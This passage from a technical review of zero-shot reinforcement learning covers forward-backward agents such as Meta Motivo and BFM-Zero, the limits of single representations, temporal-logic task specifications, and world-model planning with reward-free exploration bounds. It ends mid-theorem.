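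Performance also varied widely around the average. Meta Motivo earned 88% of the specialised agent's return for moving backwards, but only 1% and 3% on two tasks that required spinning about a particular horizontal axis. For standing with both wrists low, it earned slightly more than the specialised agent. With both wrists high it earned 75%, and with both at medium height only 33%, with very large variation between training runs. The medium range is 20 centimetres wide, while "low" covers 80 centimetres and "high" has no upper limit. These results are consistent with Touati and Ollivier's expectation that a short task vector loses fine detail first, although Tirinzoni and colleagues did not test that explanation.

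The return may also be the wrong measure. Fifty people who watched clips of Meta Motivo and the specialised agents judged that the two succeeded at the reward tasks about equally often, even though the specialised agents earned higher returns. They found Meta Motivo more natural in 83% of the reward tasks and the specialised agent more natural in 4%. A reward for moving forward doesn't penalise flailing arms, but the human recordings discourage it without the person having to specify it. The recordings also limit what the person can ask for. The specialised agents tended to reach poses faster, in ways that looked less human, and someone who cares only about speed would prefer that.

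### Trying new rewards on a real robot

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to the Unitree G1, a real humanoid robot with 29 joints. They trained the agent entirely in simulation, using 40 long human motions fitted to the robot's body. The policy received only what the robot can sense about itself, including its last few observations and actions. During training, they varied the robot's weight, floor friction and other physical properties, and penalised movements that might damage the hardware or that the simulator models badly. Removing these penalties made little difference to the scores in simulation, but it made the real robot highly unstable.

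Li and colleagues tested their agents on 24 reward functions in simulation. The rewards covered standing, walking in several directions, turning, sitting, crouching and raising the arms, and eight of them combined arm movements with walking or turning. Out of a maximum return of 500, an idealised agent with full information and fixed physics averaged 299, and the version meant for the robot averaged 222, which is 26% lower. But the robot version's error was only 2.5% higher than the idealised agent's when following motions and 11% higher when reaching poses. Li and colleagues attribute part of the larger drop in return to sparse rewards, which penalise small mistakes heavily. They compared the robot version with an idealised version of the same method, so the scores don't show how well an agent trained for each reward would have done.

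On the real robot, they tried rewards for moving and turning at a given speed, holding the wrists at a given height, and lowering the pelvis to sit or crouch. They also added rewards together to make the robot walk backwards with its arms raised. They show the robot doing these tasks but report no returns or success rates. They also show it recovering after people kicked it, pushed it and dragged it to the ground.

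The real robot's error was measured only on following six motions. It averaged 1.14 radians, compared with 0.80 in a simulator with varied physics. Spread evenly over 29 joints, that would be about 12 degrees per joint on the robot and 9 in simulation. Li and colleagues describe the difference as only 0.0117 radians, or 0.7 degrees, per joint, which is roughly the total gap divided by 29. But their measure is the square root of the summed squared joint errors, so it is better to divide by √29, which gives 3.6 degrees. The robot also started from a random pose, which added to the error.

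When the original task vector was not good enough, the researchers could sometimes search for a better one. With a 4-kilogram weight on its torso, the robot lost its balance on one leg within 5 seconds. After the search, it balanced for more than 15 seconds with the same networks. The search is a form of adaptation, so the result is no longer zero-shot, but it requires far less work than retraining the policy.

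### Finding the right task vector

An agent may fail because it never learnt the right policy, or because the calculation that turns a reward into a task vector gives the wrong vector. Li and colleagues could separate these causes by varying the length of the task vector and doing two training runs for each length.

| Length of task vector | Error in following motions | Average return on rewards |
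|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.40 | 214 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 273 |
| 512 | 0.92 | 307 |
| 1,024 | 0.90 | 252 |

The longest task vectors gave the best results for following motions, but returns on reward tasks fell. The researchers then searched for better task vectors on selected tasks, including some where the agent with 1,024-number vectors had done badly. With the vectors found by the search, that agent matched or beat the agents with 32-number and 256-number vectors. It had therefore already learnt good policies for those tasks, but the vectors computed with the usual average, E[r(s)B(s)], had not produced them.

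The average also depends on which states the reward is applied to. In one test, states from the human recordings gave better results overall than states from the agent's own experience, especially for walking, but the latter worked better for turning, crouching and moving with the body low. Even within one source, different random samples of states produced different policies. For one reward meant to make the robot stand still, a few samples led to very poor behaviour. A person can try several samples and watch the results, but the first attempt may go badly.

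Meta Motivo multiplies each state's contribution to the task vector by e¹⁰ʳ, where r is the state's reward, which Tirinzoni and colleagues found worked better than the plain average. A state with a reward of 1 then counts about 300 times as much as one with a reward of 0.5, compared with twice as much under the plain average. The task vector therefore depends almost entirely on the highest-reward states in the sample. This makes the request more like a set of target states, and it may lose the differences between moderately good outcomes. The proof that a forward-backward agent is optimal for every reward function uses the plain average, so it doesn't cover this version.

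### Can one representation really cover all rewards?

That proof also assumes that exact forward and backward networks exist. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach prove that in an environment with finitely many states and actions, an exact representation needs at least as many numbers as there are state-action pairs. In the corridor, five numbers were enough when the reward depended only on the cell. If the reward can also depend on which of the three actions the agent takes, the representation needs fifteen.

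The successor measure of one policy can be written as a table with a row and a column for every state–action pair, where no row is a weighted sum of the others. If F and B each produce d numbers, their product has at most d independent rows. When d is smaller than the number of state–action pairs, the product loses some information, however well the networks are trained. A robot with continuous positions has infinitely many state–action pairs, so no finite d is enough.

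Zheng and colleagues also prove that if the task vector has too few numbers, the predicted values can be wrong by any amount for some rewards. One way to find such a reward is to choose reward values for the states and actions that cancel out in E[rB], which makes the task vector zero. The agent then predicts that every action is worth nothing. Multiplying the reward by 1,000 leaves the task vector at zero, so the error becomes 1,000 times larger. But the theorem doesn't cover how often people would ask for such rewards, and the results of Li and colleagues show that a few hundred numbers can support many useful rewards.

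It is also unclear whether forward-backward training converges to a good solution. In ordinary value learning for a fixed policy, each exact update shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge. In forward-backward training, F determines the policy, and the policy determines what F should predict, so each update changes the target. Zheng and colleagues prove that the forward-backward update doesn't always shrink errors this way, so the standard convergence proof fails. They leave open whether training converges for some other reason.

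The researchers looked for the problem in an environment with only three states and three actions, where they could calculate the right answers. After 100,000 training steps, the forward-backward agent's estimates of future visits still had an error of about 0.04. Its predictions also changed slightly when they rescaled the reward or added a constant, which should make no difference once the change in scale is taken into account. The policy differed only slightly from the best one, so this is evidence of inexact learning more than of useless behaviour.

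### Improving the policy only once

Zheng and colleagues' one-step method avoids the moving target because F describes only the policy that made the recordings and doesn't take a task vector as input. A second network then learns to choose actions with a high F(s, a) · z for many task vectors. In the three-state environment, the one-step method's errors fell below one ten-millionth within 40,000 training steps. Its task was easier, though, because it had to predict the results of one fixed policy rather than those of the best policy for every reward.

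This simplification can make the agent miss out on much of the available reward. Suppose the recorded corridor agent almost always walks left and stays in cell 1. The new reward is 0.1 per step in cell 1 and 1 per step in cell 5. From cell 3, the one-step agent compares its actions assuming it will behave like the recorded agent afterwards. Moving left is worth about 0.81. Moving right is worth about 0.66, because the recorded agent would turn back before reaching cell 5. The one-step agent therefore goes left, although walking to cell 5 and staying there would return 8.1. Further rounds of improvement could find the better route, but this method stops after one.

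The researchers compared the two methods on recordings from two benchmarks, ExORL and OGBench, and gave the agents each reward only after training. In the table, the first four scores are returns and the others are success rates in per cent. The last column gives the best score among the other zero-shot methods they tested, up to five in each environment.

| Environment | Forward-backward | One-step | Best other method |
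|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Robot arm | 10 | 22 | 23 |
| Large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Maze with teleporters | 16 | 11 | 29 |
| Moving one cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Several objects | 6 | 8 | 19 |
| Moving one cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Several objects, from images | 13 | 16 | 11 |

The one-step method beat the original in eight of the ten environments and scored about 1.4 times as high on average. Much of that gain comes from the four-legged robot and the robot arm, where the original scored less than half as much, and many of the other differences are within the variation between training runs. Because earlier papers reported inconsistent scores on the same benchmarks, Zheng and colleagues reimplemented all the methods and used the same settings where possible. Their results suggest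 that stable learning often helps more than extra rounds of improvement on these tasks, but they don't show that one round is enough for every reward.

The maze and cube results also suggest that methods perform worse when they must accept any reward. In Park and colleagues' tests, HIQL, which accepts only target states, succeeded 91% of the time in the large maze with a four-legged robot, and 89% of the time when moving one cube from images. The best reward-general methods in the table reached 34% and 14%. The experiments used different networks and settings, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. Touati and Ollivier's early tests showed no such gap, but they used much simpler environments and let the agent collect new experience.

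### The rewards an agent practises on

Many reward-general agents train on task vectors drawn evenly from all directions. In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) argue that most of these random tasks teach the agent very little, although sampling evenly seems fair when future tasks are unknown.

A policy with successor features ψ, averaged over starting states, has a return of ψ · z on task z. If the returns of different policies are almost equal, the algorithm has little to learn from, so Bendib and colleagues calculate how much the returns vary between policies. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances of ψ along its d main directions. When z has length 1 and a random direction, the average variance in return is

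(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d.

Suppose the policies differ in only five directions, with a variance of 1 in each. With task vectors of 50 numbers, the average variance per number is 5/50 = 0.1. With 500 numbers it is 0.01, and errors in the networks can easily hide such small differences. The physics of the body limits what an agent can do, so adding numbers to the task vector doesn't necessarily add new behaviours. If the extra numbers did capture new differences between policies, the total variance would rise too, so the average might not shrink.

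Bendib and colleagues instead take a random stretch of the recordings, add up its discounted features and rescale the result to length 1 to get a task vector. This vector rewards the agent for moving roughly as the recording did. The method needs no change to how the features are learned, and they report that it raised zero-shot performance by an average of 20% across several environments and algorithms. Meta Motivo draws most of its training tasks from human motions in a similar way, but also keeps some random directions. An agent that practises only on recorded behaviour gets less practice at anything the recordings leave out.

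More practice can't fully make up for missing data either, as Jeen found with maze recordings that had no leftward movements. Li and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they trained only on part of a different motion collection. Returns on their rewards fell, probably because the original collection contained more movements like the ones they tested.

### How new the test rewards were

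None of these agents trained on the exact reward functions in their tests, but most of the tests required behaviour close to what the agents had seen in training. Meta Motivo followed 83% of the test motions and the same share of the training motions. The test motions were a tenth of the collections that also supplied the training motions, so this result is strong evidence of interpolation but little evidence of extrapolation. Of the 50 target poses, 38 came from motions in the training set.

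The humanoid rewards were more varied, and only some led to behaviour like the recordings. Tirinzoni and colleagues acknowledge that Meta Motivo performs poorly on tasks far from its motion-capture data, such as moving along the ground. Walking backwards with raised arms is an example of combinatorial interpolation, because the agent may have learned both movements but not the combination. Li and colleagues included such combinations in their simulated tests, which makes those tests harder than ones with a single familiar movement at a time. They also tested their agent on motions from a collection it hadn't trained on, and it followed them about as closely as the training motions. But it was less accurate at reaching poses from the new collection, with an error of 1.47 compared with 1.10.

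All the rewards for both humanoids concerned the agent's body. Neither agent could see objects or a map, so nobody could ask it to fetch a cup or go to another room. The research teams also wrote the reward functions themselves, with values between 0 and 1 and often with tolerances around the target. A fairer test of whether these agents are useful to other people would include rewards those people wrote, with the kinds of mistakes Booth and colleagues found.

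## Can formal task languages suit both people and optimisers?

Some requests, such as to do two jobs in order or to stay out of a room until the work is finished, depend on what happens along the way, so the agent's state has to include the relevant history. A formal task language lets a person write the request in a precise notation, from which a program works out which parts of the history matter. One widely used language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs.

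### Writing an instruction as a formula

In LTL, an event is a statement that is true or false at each step, such as "the robot is holding the cup". Formulas combine events using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and four operators about time.

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p (next) | p is true at the next step |
| F p (eventually) | p is true now or at some later step |
| G p (always) | p is true now and at every later step |
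| p U q (until) | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that |

Consider the instruction "fetch the cup, then go to the door, and never enter the kitchen". Let cup mean that the robot is holding the cup, door that it is at the door, and kitchen that it is in the kitchen. A natural translation is

F(cup ∧ F door) ∧ G ¬kitchen.

The part in brackets is true at any step when the robot has the cup and will be at the door then or later. The F in front means the bracketed part must be true at some step, and G ¬kitchen means the robot must never be in the kitchen.

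LTL can also express two corridor requests that a target state could not. "Reach cell 5 without entering cell 2" becomes ¬cell2 U cell5. "Keep walking up and down" becomes G F cell1 ∧ G F cell5, which means that the agent visits each end infinitely often. LTL still cannot express "use as little energy as possible", because a formula is either satisfied or not, and LTL doesn't rank the ways of satisfying it.

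### Turning the history into a state

Standard algorithms convert an LTL formula into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as events occur. The household instruction needs four states.

| Automaton state | Still to do | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Get the cup, then reach the door | Cup leads to 1 (or to 2 if the robot is already at the door), kitchen to "failed" |
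| 1 | Reach the door | Door leads to 2, kitchen to "failed" |
| 2 | Stay out of the kitchen | Kitchen leads to "failed" |
| Failed | Nothing can help | Nothing |

Suppose the corridor agent starts in cell 3. The cup is in cell 4, the kitchen is in cell 5 and the door is in cell 1, and entering cell 4 counts as getting the cup. In cell 3, the agent must move right before it has the cup and left afterwards, which no policy that sees only the cell can do. If the agent also receives the automaton state, it can tell the two situations apart, and any ordinary learning algorithm can find the right policy. An automaton can also record the agent's first move, so the same approach handles "always move in the same direction", which no Markov reward could express.

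The reward can then be very simple. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the agent 1 when it satisfies the formula, −1 when it makes the formula impossible to satisfy, and 0 otherwise. But the robot can never receive the 1 for the household formula, because it could always enter the kitchen later. One solution is to forbid the kitchen only until the job is finished: ¬kitchen U (cup ∧ (¬kitchen U door)). Another is to use a Büchi automaton, which counts a run as successful if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. For the original formula, the accepting state is state 2, where the robot remains as long as it avoids the kitchen.

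### Learning several sub-tasks from one step

A reward machine is an automaton that specifies the reward for each move between its states. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) points out that users usually have to program the reward function anyway, so they may as well give the learning algorithm access to the function's structure.

For example, suppose the corridor agent has not yet got the cup and walks from cell 2 to cell 1. This earns nothing in machine state 0, but the same step in machine state 1 would have completed the task and earned a reward of 1. An off-policy algorithm can store both versions, so the agent starts learning the last part of the task before it has completed the first. As with hindsight relabelling, this is valid because the machine state affects the reward but not where a step leads.

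A reward machine can also supply a rough potential for reward shaping, since a program can give higher potentials to machine states closer to completing the task. Toro Icarte and Klassen report that using this structure reduced the experience agents needed and led to better policies. Reward machines can also express some tasks that LTL can't, such as visiting a place an even number of times.

### Following formulas the agent has never seen

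An agent can learn to follow new formulas by taking a formula as input and practising on many examples. A program can generate the formulas at random and check whether the agent satisfied them, which is the main advantage of formal languages over ordinary language for training.

In LTL2Action, a neural network takes the formula as input, and a program rewrites the formula after each step to leave only the unfinished part of the task. Once the robot has the cup, ¬kitchen U (cup ∧ (¬kitchen U door)) becomes ¬kitchen U door. Vaezipoor and colleagues proved that the best policy given the current state and the remaining formula does as well as the best policy given the whole history.

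The agents trained on a 7 × 7 grid containing 12 letters, each in two places. One family of tasks required them to visit letters in given orders, and had more than 5 × 10³⁹ possible formulas. A second family also named letters to avoid at each stage. With so many possible formulas, the agents met mostly new ones even in the ordinary tests, where the best version earned an average reward of 1.0 on the first family and 0.97 on the second.

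Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, train the policy without any formulas. It practises on random sequences of events to reach, each with events to avoid in the meantime. When a person supplies a formula, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. A program builds the Büchi automaton and lists the routes through it that would satisfy the formula.
2. It converts each route into a sequence of events to reach and avoid.
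3. The value function estimates how well the agent would do on each sequence from its current position.
4. The agent follows the best sequence until the automaton changes state, then chooses again.

This lets the agent compare alternatives before committing to one. In one test, it could go to a green or a yellow region but had to avoid a blue one, which made green the riskier choice. DeepLTL succeeded in 79.6% of attempts and LTL2Action in 50.2%. A method that ignored the forbidden region when choosing its route succeeded in 9.2%. On 16 complicated formulas in three environments, DeepLTL's success rates ranged from 86% to 100% and LTL2Action's from 7% to 100%.

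A precise formula still doesn't fully determine the agent's behaviour. DeepLTL discounts every step, so it may accept a lower chance of success to finish sooner. Suppose a safe route takes 20 steps and always works, while a short cut takes 5 steps and works 90% of the time, with no reward or penalty otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.98, the safe route is worth 0.67 and the short cut 0.81. With a factor of 0.998, they are worth 0.96 and 0.89, so the safe route becomes the better choice. Jackermeier and Abate used both factors, in different environments. They also describe an alternative that discounts only visits to accepting states, which removes the preference for speed.

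### Longer formulas than in training

The table shows results on formulas longer or more complicated than those the agents trained on. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) presents StructLTL, a more recent method. The LTL2Action figures are average rewards, which equal success rates here because the agent could not break any rule.

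| Method | Most complicated in training | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 5 letters in order | 15 letters in order | 98% |
| LTL2Action | 4 sequences in parallel | 12 sequences in parallel | 99% |
| DeepLTL | 3 stages | 12 letters in order | 98% |
| DeepLTL | 3 stages | 6 stages, each with a letter to avoid | 95% |
| StructLTL | 2 events true at once | 3 events true at once | 77–97% |

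Kirk and colleagues thought extrapolation unlikely with standard methods, but here it depends largely on the program, which removes each part of the formula as the agent completes it. When Vaezipoor and colleagues gave a network the original formula throughout, its average reward on letter sequences fell from 0.87 in the ordinary test to 0.03 on longer sequences.

Rules that apply at the same time are harder to separate. LTL2Action trained on up to two parallel sequences with letters to avoid, and when tested on three, it earned an average reward of only 0.64. Since breaking a rule gives a reward of −1, its success rate must have been between 64% and 82%.

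Results also depend heavily on how researchers train and run the methods. In Jackermeier and Abate's tests, LTL2Action completed only 13% of the six-stage tasks with letters to avoid, whereas in the original paper it earned an average reward of at least 0.98 on tasks of the same form and length. The two versions were trained on different mixtures of formulas, but neither paper isolates the cause of the gap.

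*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) avoids long inputs. Its policy receives only the next event to reach and the events to avoid, so a longer formula never gives it an unfamiliar input. The method also replaces the separate distance readings for each colour with one set for the regions the agent must reach and one for all those it must avoid. On new formulas more complicated than Jackermeier and Abate's, it averaged 95% in the letter grid and 98% when steering a simulated robot between coloured regions, compared with 76% and 87% for DeepLTL.

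An agent given only its next subgoal can't plan for the one after it. Vaezipoor and colleagues illustrate this with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Both rooms contain a blue square, but the only red square is in one room and the only green square is in the other. If the task is equally likely to be "blue, then red" or "blue, then green", an agent given only the blue subgoal at first succeeds half the time.

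Jackermeier and colleagues tested this weakness by making the green regions disappear once the agent entered a purple one. On three tasks that required foresight, Guo and colleagues' method succeeded 49% to 65% of the time, compared with 92% to 94% for StructLTL, which takes later subgoals into account. Breaking a formula into pieces makes it easier to generalise to long formulas but can lead to poor choices when one piece affects the next.

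StructLTL also handles events that can be true at the same time. Four events have 16 possible combinations, and 20 have more than a million. DeepLTL receives lists of acceptable combinations, while StructLTL receives short conditions such as "a and not c". In a simulated warehouse where an agent moves crates and vases, both methods trained on conditions requiring at most two events at once. On the six tasks that required three at once, DeepLTL's success rates ranged from 4% to 78%.

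### Combining learned goals without more training

In these methods, one network must learn to respond to every combination of events. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse et al., 2020) instead combines the value functions of tasks the agent has already learnt. For each task, the agent stores the value of ending at every possible goal, including goals that are wrong for that task.

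Suppose a robot can end an episode at a red cup, a blue cup, a red book or a blue book. It has learnt the tasks "cup" and "red". Each step gives a reward of −0.1, and the final reward is 1 for an acceptable object and 0 for any other.

| Task | Red cup, 4 steps away | Blue cup, 2 steps | Red book, 3 steps | Blue book, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Red | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
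| Cup and red | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Cup or red | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Not red | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.9 |

To combine two tasks with "and", the agent takes the smaller of each object's two values, and for "or" it takes the larger. For "not", it adds the object's value in the task where every object is acceptable to its value in the task where none is, then subtracts its value in the original task. It then heads for the object with the highest result. Two learned tasks are enough to specify any of the 16 possible sets of acceptable objects.

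Ordinary value functions would not be enough, because they record only that the best return is 0.8 for "cup" and 0.7 for "red". The smaller number, 0.7, comes from going to the red book, which isn't a cup.

The results are exact only under the strict assumptions set out in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (2026). Actions must be deterministic, rewards must not be discounted, and reaching a goal state must end the task. All tasks must share the same rewards along the way, and the final reward can take only two values. If the robot could slip and end at the wrong object, the value of heading for the red cup would depend on what the other objects were worth, and taking the smaller value could give the wrong answer.

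With only two final rewards, each task amounts to a set of acceptable end states. The algebra can therefore express "a cup that isn't red" but not "the cup, then the door". A designer could use the algebra to define the individual steps of an automaton, and the automaton would specify their order.

### Defining the events

All the LTL methods above need a program that can detect which events are true. This is easy in the experiments, because the simulator records where every letter and coloured region is. For a household robot, somebody has to build detectors for "holding the cup" and "in the kitchen", and decide whether the doorway counts as in the kitchen.

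Small detector errors can ruin long tasks. Suppose the kitchen detector gives a false alarm on 1% of steps, independently. Over 300 steps, about as long as DeepLTL took on some tasks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 95%, and one is enough to make the agent treat the formula as violated. Cutting that chance to 3% would require a false-alarm rate of one step in 10,000. Jackermeier and colleagues still list the need for perfect detectors as a limitation, and suggest that large pre-trained models might do the detecting instead.

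Generalising to new events is also harder than generalising to new formulas. Vaezipoor and colleagues tested an agent on letters it had never seen, where each letter had the same numerical code in the formula as on the grid. The agent earned an average return of 0.61 when every letter was new, compared with −0.37 for random actions. It could use the matching codes to locate each new letter. A robot that has never had a cup detector cannot use the word "cup" in a formula to locate a cup in the same way.

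Even with perfect detectors, rewards from formulas are sparse. Vaezipoor and colleagues limited the coloured-region tasks to two stages because the agent rarely earned a reward on longer ones. Later methods start with short sequences and lengthen them as the agent improves. Building the automaton can also become impractical, because its size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. However, a formula's length does not reliably predict how hard it is for the agent. DeepLTL succeeded 98% of the time on a formula whose automaton had 656 states, but only 82% of the time on a short one that required avoiding five letters at once.

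### Whether people can read and write the formulas

A formula has only one meaning, but it may not be the one its author intended. The earlier translation of the household instruction is an example. F(cup ∧ F door) requires the robot to hold the cup at some point and be at the door then or later, so a robot that picks up the cup, drops it and walks to the door satisfies the formula. To make the robot keep holding the cup until it reaches the door, the person would have to write F(cup ∧ (cup U (cup ∧ door))).

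Other plausible translations fail in different ways. F cup ∧ F door lets the robot get the cup and reach the door in either order. G(cup → F door) means "whenever you have the cup, go to the door at some point", so a robot that never touches the cup satisfies it.

*Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied such misunderstandings among researchers and learners through three written surveys and a round of think-aloud interviews. Participants translated between formulas and English in both directions, and judged whether sequences of events satisfied a formula. The study found several misconceptions, which could come from misreading the notation or misunderstanding what the operators mean.

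*STL* ("Surprisingly Tricky Logic", 2023) tested whether people could use temporal-logic specifications to check how a system would behave. Its participants included experts and people with no earlier training in formal methods. It concludes that such specifications are not inherently easy for people to interpret and that experts overestimate how easy they are. Someone instructing a robot might need only a few standard patterns, which could reduce mistakes, but they would probably have less training than many of these participants.

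Some mistakes are easier to find in a formula than in a reward function. A program can generate sequences of events that satisfy the formula and show them to the person before the robot moves, and one might include the dropped cup.

Vaezipoor and colleagues, like Jackermeier and Abate, also point to programs that translate ordinary language into LTL. These programs save people from writing formulas, but someone who can't read LTL can't directly check the translation.

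## Does an agent need a model of the world to take on new goals?

The agents described so far learnt during training how to behave for a range of goals. A more direct approach is to learn only a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Once a person supplies a reward, the agent plans by using the model to compare possible actions under that reward.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers also use the term "world model" for video generators and for systems that predict observations and actions together. Some of these learn only how recorded scenes tend to continue, but a planner needs a model that predicts how the environment responds to an action.

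### Planning for whatever reward arrives

In a small environment, the model can be a table of counts. If the corridor agent has tried to move right from cell 3 a hundred times and reached cell 4 on 90 of those tries, the model gives that result a probability of 0.9.

Suppose moves in the corridor always succeed and the person names cell 5 as the goal. Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts with a value of zero in every cell and then sweeps through the cells repeatedly. Each sweep sets a cell's value to 0.9 times the highest value among the cells the agent can reach from it in one step, where the goal counts as 1.

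| Sweep | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

After four sweeps, these are the values of the best policy. If the person changes the goal to cell 1, the agent repeats the sweeps with the same model and gets the mirror image of these values, without new experience or training.

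The planner uses the reward function directly, so it doesn't lose detail by compressing the reward into a short task vector. It can also handle goals that depend on history by tracking an automaton's state alongside the predicted cell. The person still has to state the reward correctly, but they can look at the planned route before the agent moves and may notice a mistake.

### What planning costs

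Planning takes computation each time the goal changes. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and 100 sweeps, value iteration needs up to 400 million multiplications, which a computer can do quickly. But a robot with 29 joints has 10²⁹ possible states even if each joint has only ten positions, so its planner can try only a limited number of action sequences in the model, and usually has to repeat this as the robot moves. A forward-backward agent calculates its task vector once per goal and then only has to run its policy network at each step. Di Ventura and colleagues don't count planning as zero-shot.

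Prediction errors also build up. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it predicts a whole 100-step route correctly only 37% of the time. Replanning after every step lets the agent start from its actual position, but it still has to choose between routes whose ends it predicts badly.

A planner also tends to choose routes whose returns the model overestimates, because it picks the route with the highest predicted return. Suppose ten routes all have a true return of 0.5, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will average about 0.65. With 100 routes, it will average about 0.75, although the agent still gets 0.5. The harm is greater when the true returns differ, because the planner may choose a worse route. If a robot's recordings contain only one jump across a gap, and it happened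 to succeed, a model based on counts gives jumping a success rate of 100%. The planner will then jump whenever the goal is on the other side.

One remedy is to make the planner pessimistic. In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) reduce each action's reward by a penalty based on the model's uncertainty about the action's result. The penalty would be large for a jump recorded only once. But the agent may also avoid an unfamiliar route that would have worked.

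Policies that don't plan can make similar mistakes, as Jeen's agent did with actions missing from its recordings. Agents of both kinds need experience that covers the environment well.

### Exploring before anyone has chosen a reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to collect such experience. They had in mind designers who revise their rewards by trial and error and would otherwise have to collect new data for each version. In their set-up, the agent explores for a number of episodes without any reward. It then receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen, and must compute a near-optimal policy from its recordings alone. Their algorithm has four steps:

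1. For each state and time step, invent a reward of 1 for being there at that time and 0 otherwise, and train policies to earn it. Make these policies act at random once they arrive.
2. Collect episodes using policies drawn at random from the whole set.
3. Count how often each action led to each next state, and use the proportions as the world model.
4. When a reward function arrives, plan with the model.

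An agent can't learn what happens in a state that even the best policy for reaching it visits only once in a million episodes. But the agent can ignore that state, because it adds almost nothing to any policy's return. Jin and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the model predicts the return of every policy to within ε for every reward function at once. If the planner finds a policy within ε of the best one according to the model, that policy is within 3ε of the best one in reality. The model may underestimate the return of the truly best policy by ε, the planner may fall short by ε, and the model may overestimate the return of the planner's chosen policy by ε.

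The next table gives the number of episodes needed, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and ε the acceptable loss in return. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The formulas leave out constants, logarithms and terms that matter less as ε shrinks.

| The agent prepares for | Enough episodes | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Any reward, according to Jin and colleagues | H⁵S²A/ε² | H²S²A/ε² |
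| Any reward, according to later work | H³S²A/ε² | H³S²A/ε² |
| A limited list of rewards fixed in advance | H³SA/ε² | H³SA/ε² |

Ménard and colleagues lowered the upper bound for any reward to H³S²A/ε² in 2021. Ridel and Cohen then proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors when the effects of actions may change from one time step to the next.

### Why preparing for every reward takes more experience

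Jin and colleagues compared their lower bound with the amount of experience needed to learn a near-optimal policy for a single reward chosen in advance, which is about H²SA/ε². Preparing for every reward therefore takes S times as much experience.

Suppose that pressing a button sends the agent to one of 100 rooms, all equally likely, and the agent has to learn the button's effect from experience. If it already knows that 50 particular rooms are worth 1 and the rest 0, it needs to estimate only one number, the average reward. After 100 presses, its estimate is typically off by about 0.04.

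If the agent learns the reward only after it has finished pressing the button, it has to estimate the probability of reaching every room. After 100 presses, it has still not seen about 37 of the rooms. A reward of 1 in exactly those rooms would make the button worth 0.37, but the model would predict zero. Reducing this worst-case error to 0.04 takes about 10,000 presses. Under most rewards, the errors for individual rooms partly cancel, but there is always some reward under which they add up.

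To prove the lower bound, Jin and colleagues placed many such buttons at the ends of a branching path, so that a reward function can send the agent to any one of them. The agent then has to learn roughly S probabilities for each of A actions in roughly S states, which gives the factor S²A.

People rarely choose rewards that happen to target a model's errors. Ridel and Cohen also analysed agents that know a list of possible rewards before they explore. The list can be long, provided its length grows only polynomially with S, A and H. The main term in the number of episodes is then H³SA/ε², which is the same as for one reward and S times smaller than for all possible rewards.

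However, the full saving is proven only when the agent has to be very accurate. Ridel and Cohen's upper bound includes a second term, H⁴S²A/ε, which is larger than the first unless ε is below 1/(HS). With 100 states and 20 steps, that threshold is 0.0005, out of a possible return of 20. In the same environment with four actions, the bound they improved on required an accuracy of about two parts in a trillion.

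All these results concern environments small enough to list in a table, and Ridel and Cohen leave larger environments and practical tests to future work. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) extends the theory to environments whose transition probabilities are a weighted sum of d known features. In these environments, H⁵d²/ε² episodes are enough, regardless of the number of states. But the paper cites a proof that if only the optimal Q-values have this form, the number of episodes can grow exponentially with H. An agent that must prepare for every reward in a large environment therefore needs to know something about how the environment works.

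### Do agents that never plan learn a model anyway?

Many of the agents in earlier sections take on new goals without an explicit world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide range of goals that take many steps must still have learnt how its environment works, however it was trained or designed.

The result assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the effects of actions don't change over time. The agent sees the full state and doesn't choose its actions at random. Each goal is a sequence of conditions, or several alternative sequences joined by "or". As in temporal logic, each condition must be met now, at the next step or eventually. A goal's depth is the number of conditions in its longest sequence.

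The theorem covers any "bounded goal-conditioned agent", which has a failure rate δ and a maximum depth n. For every goal of depth n or less, it must satisfy

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success.

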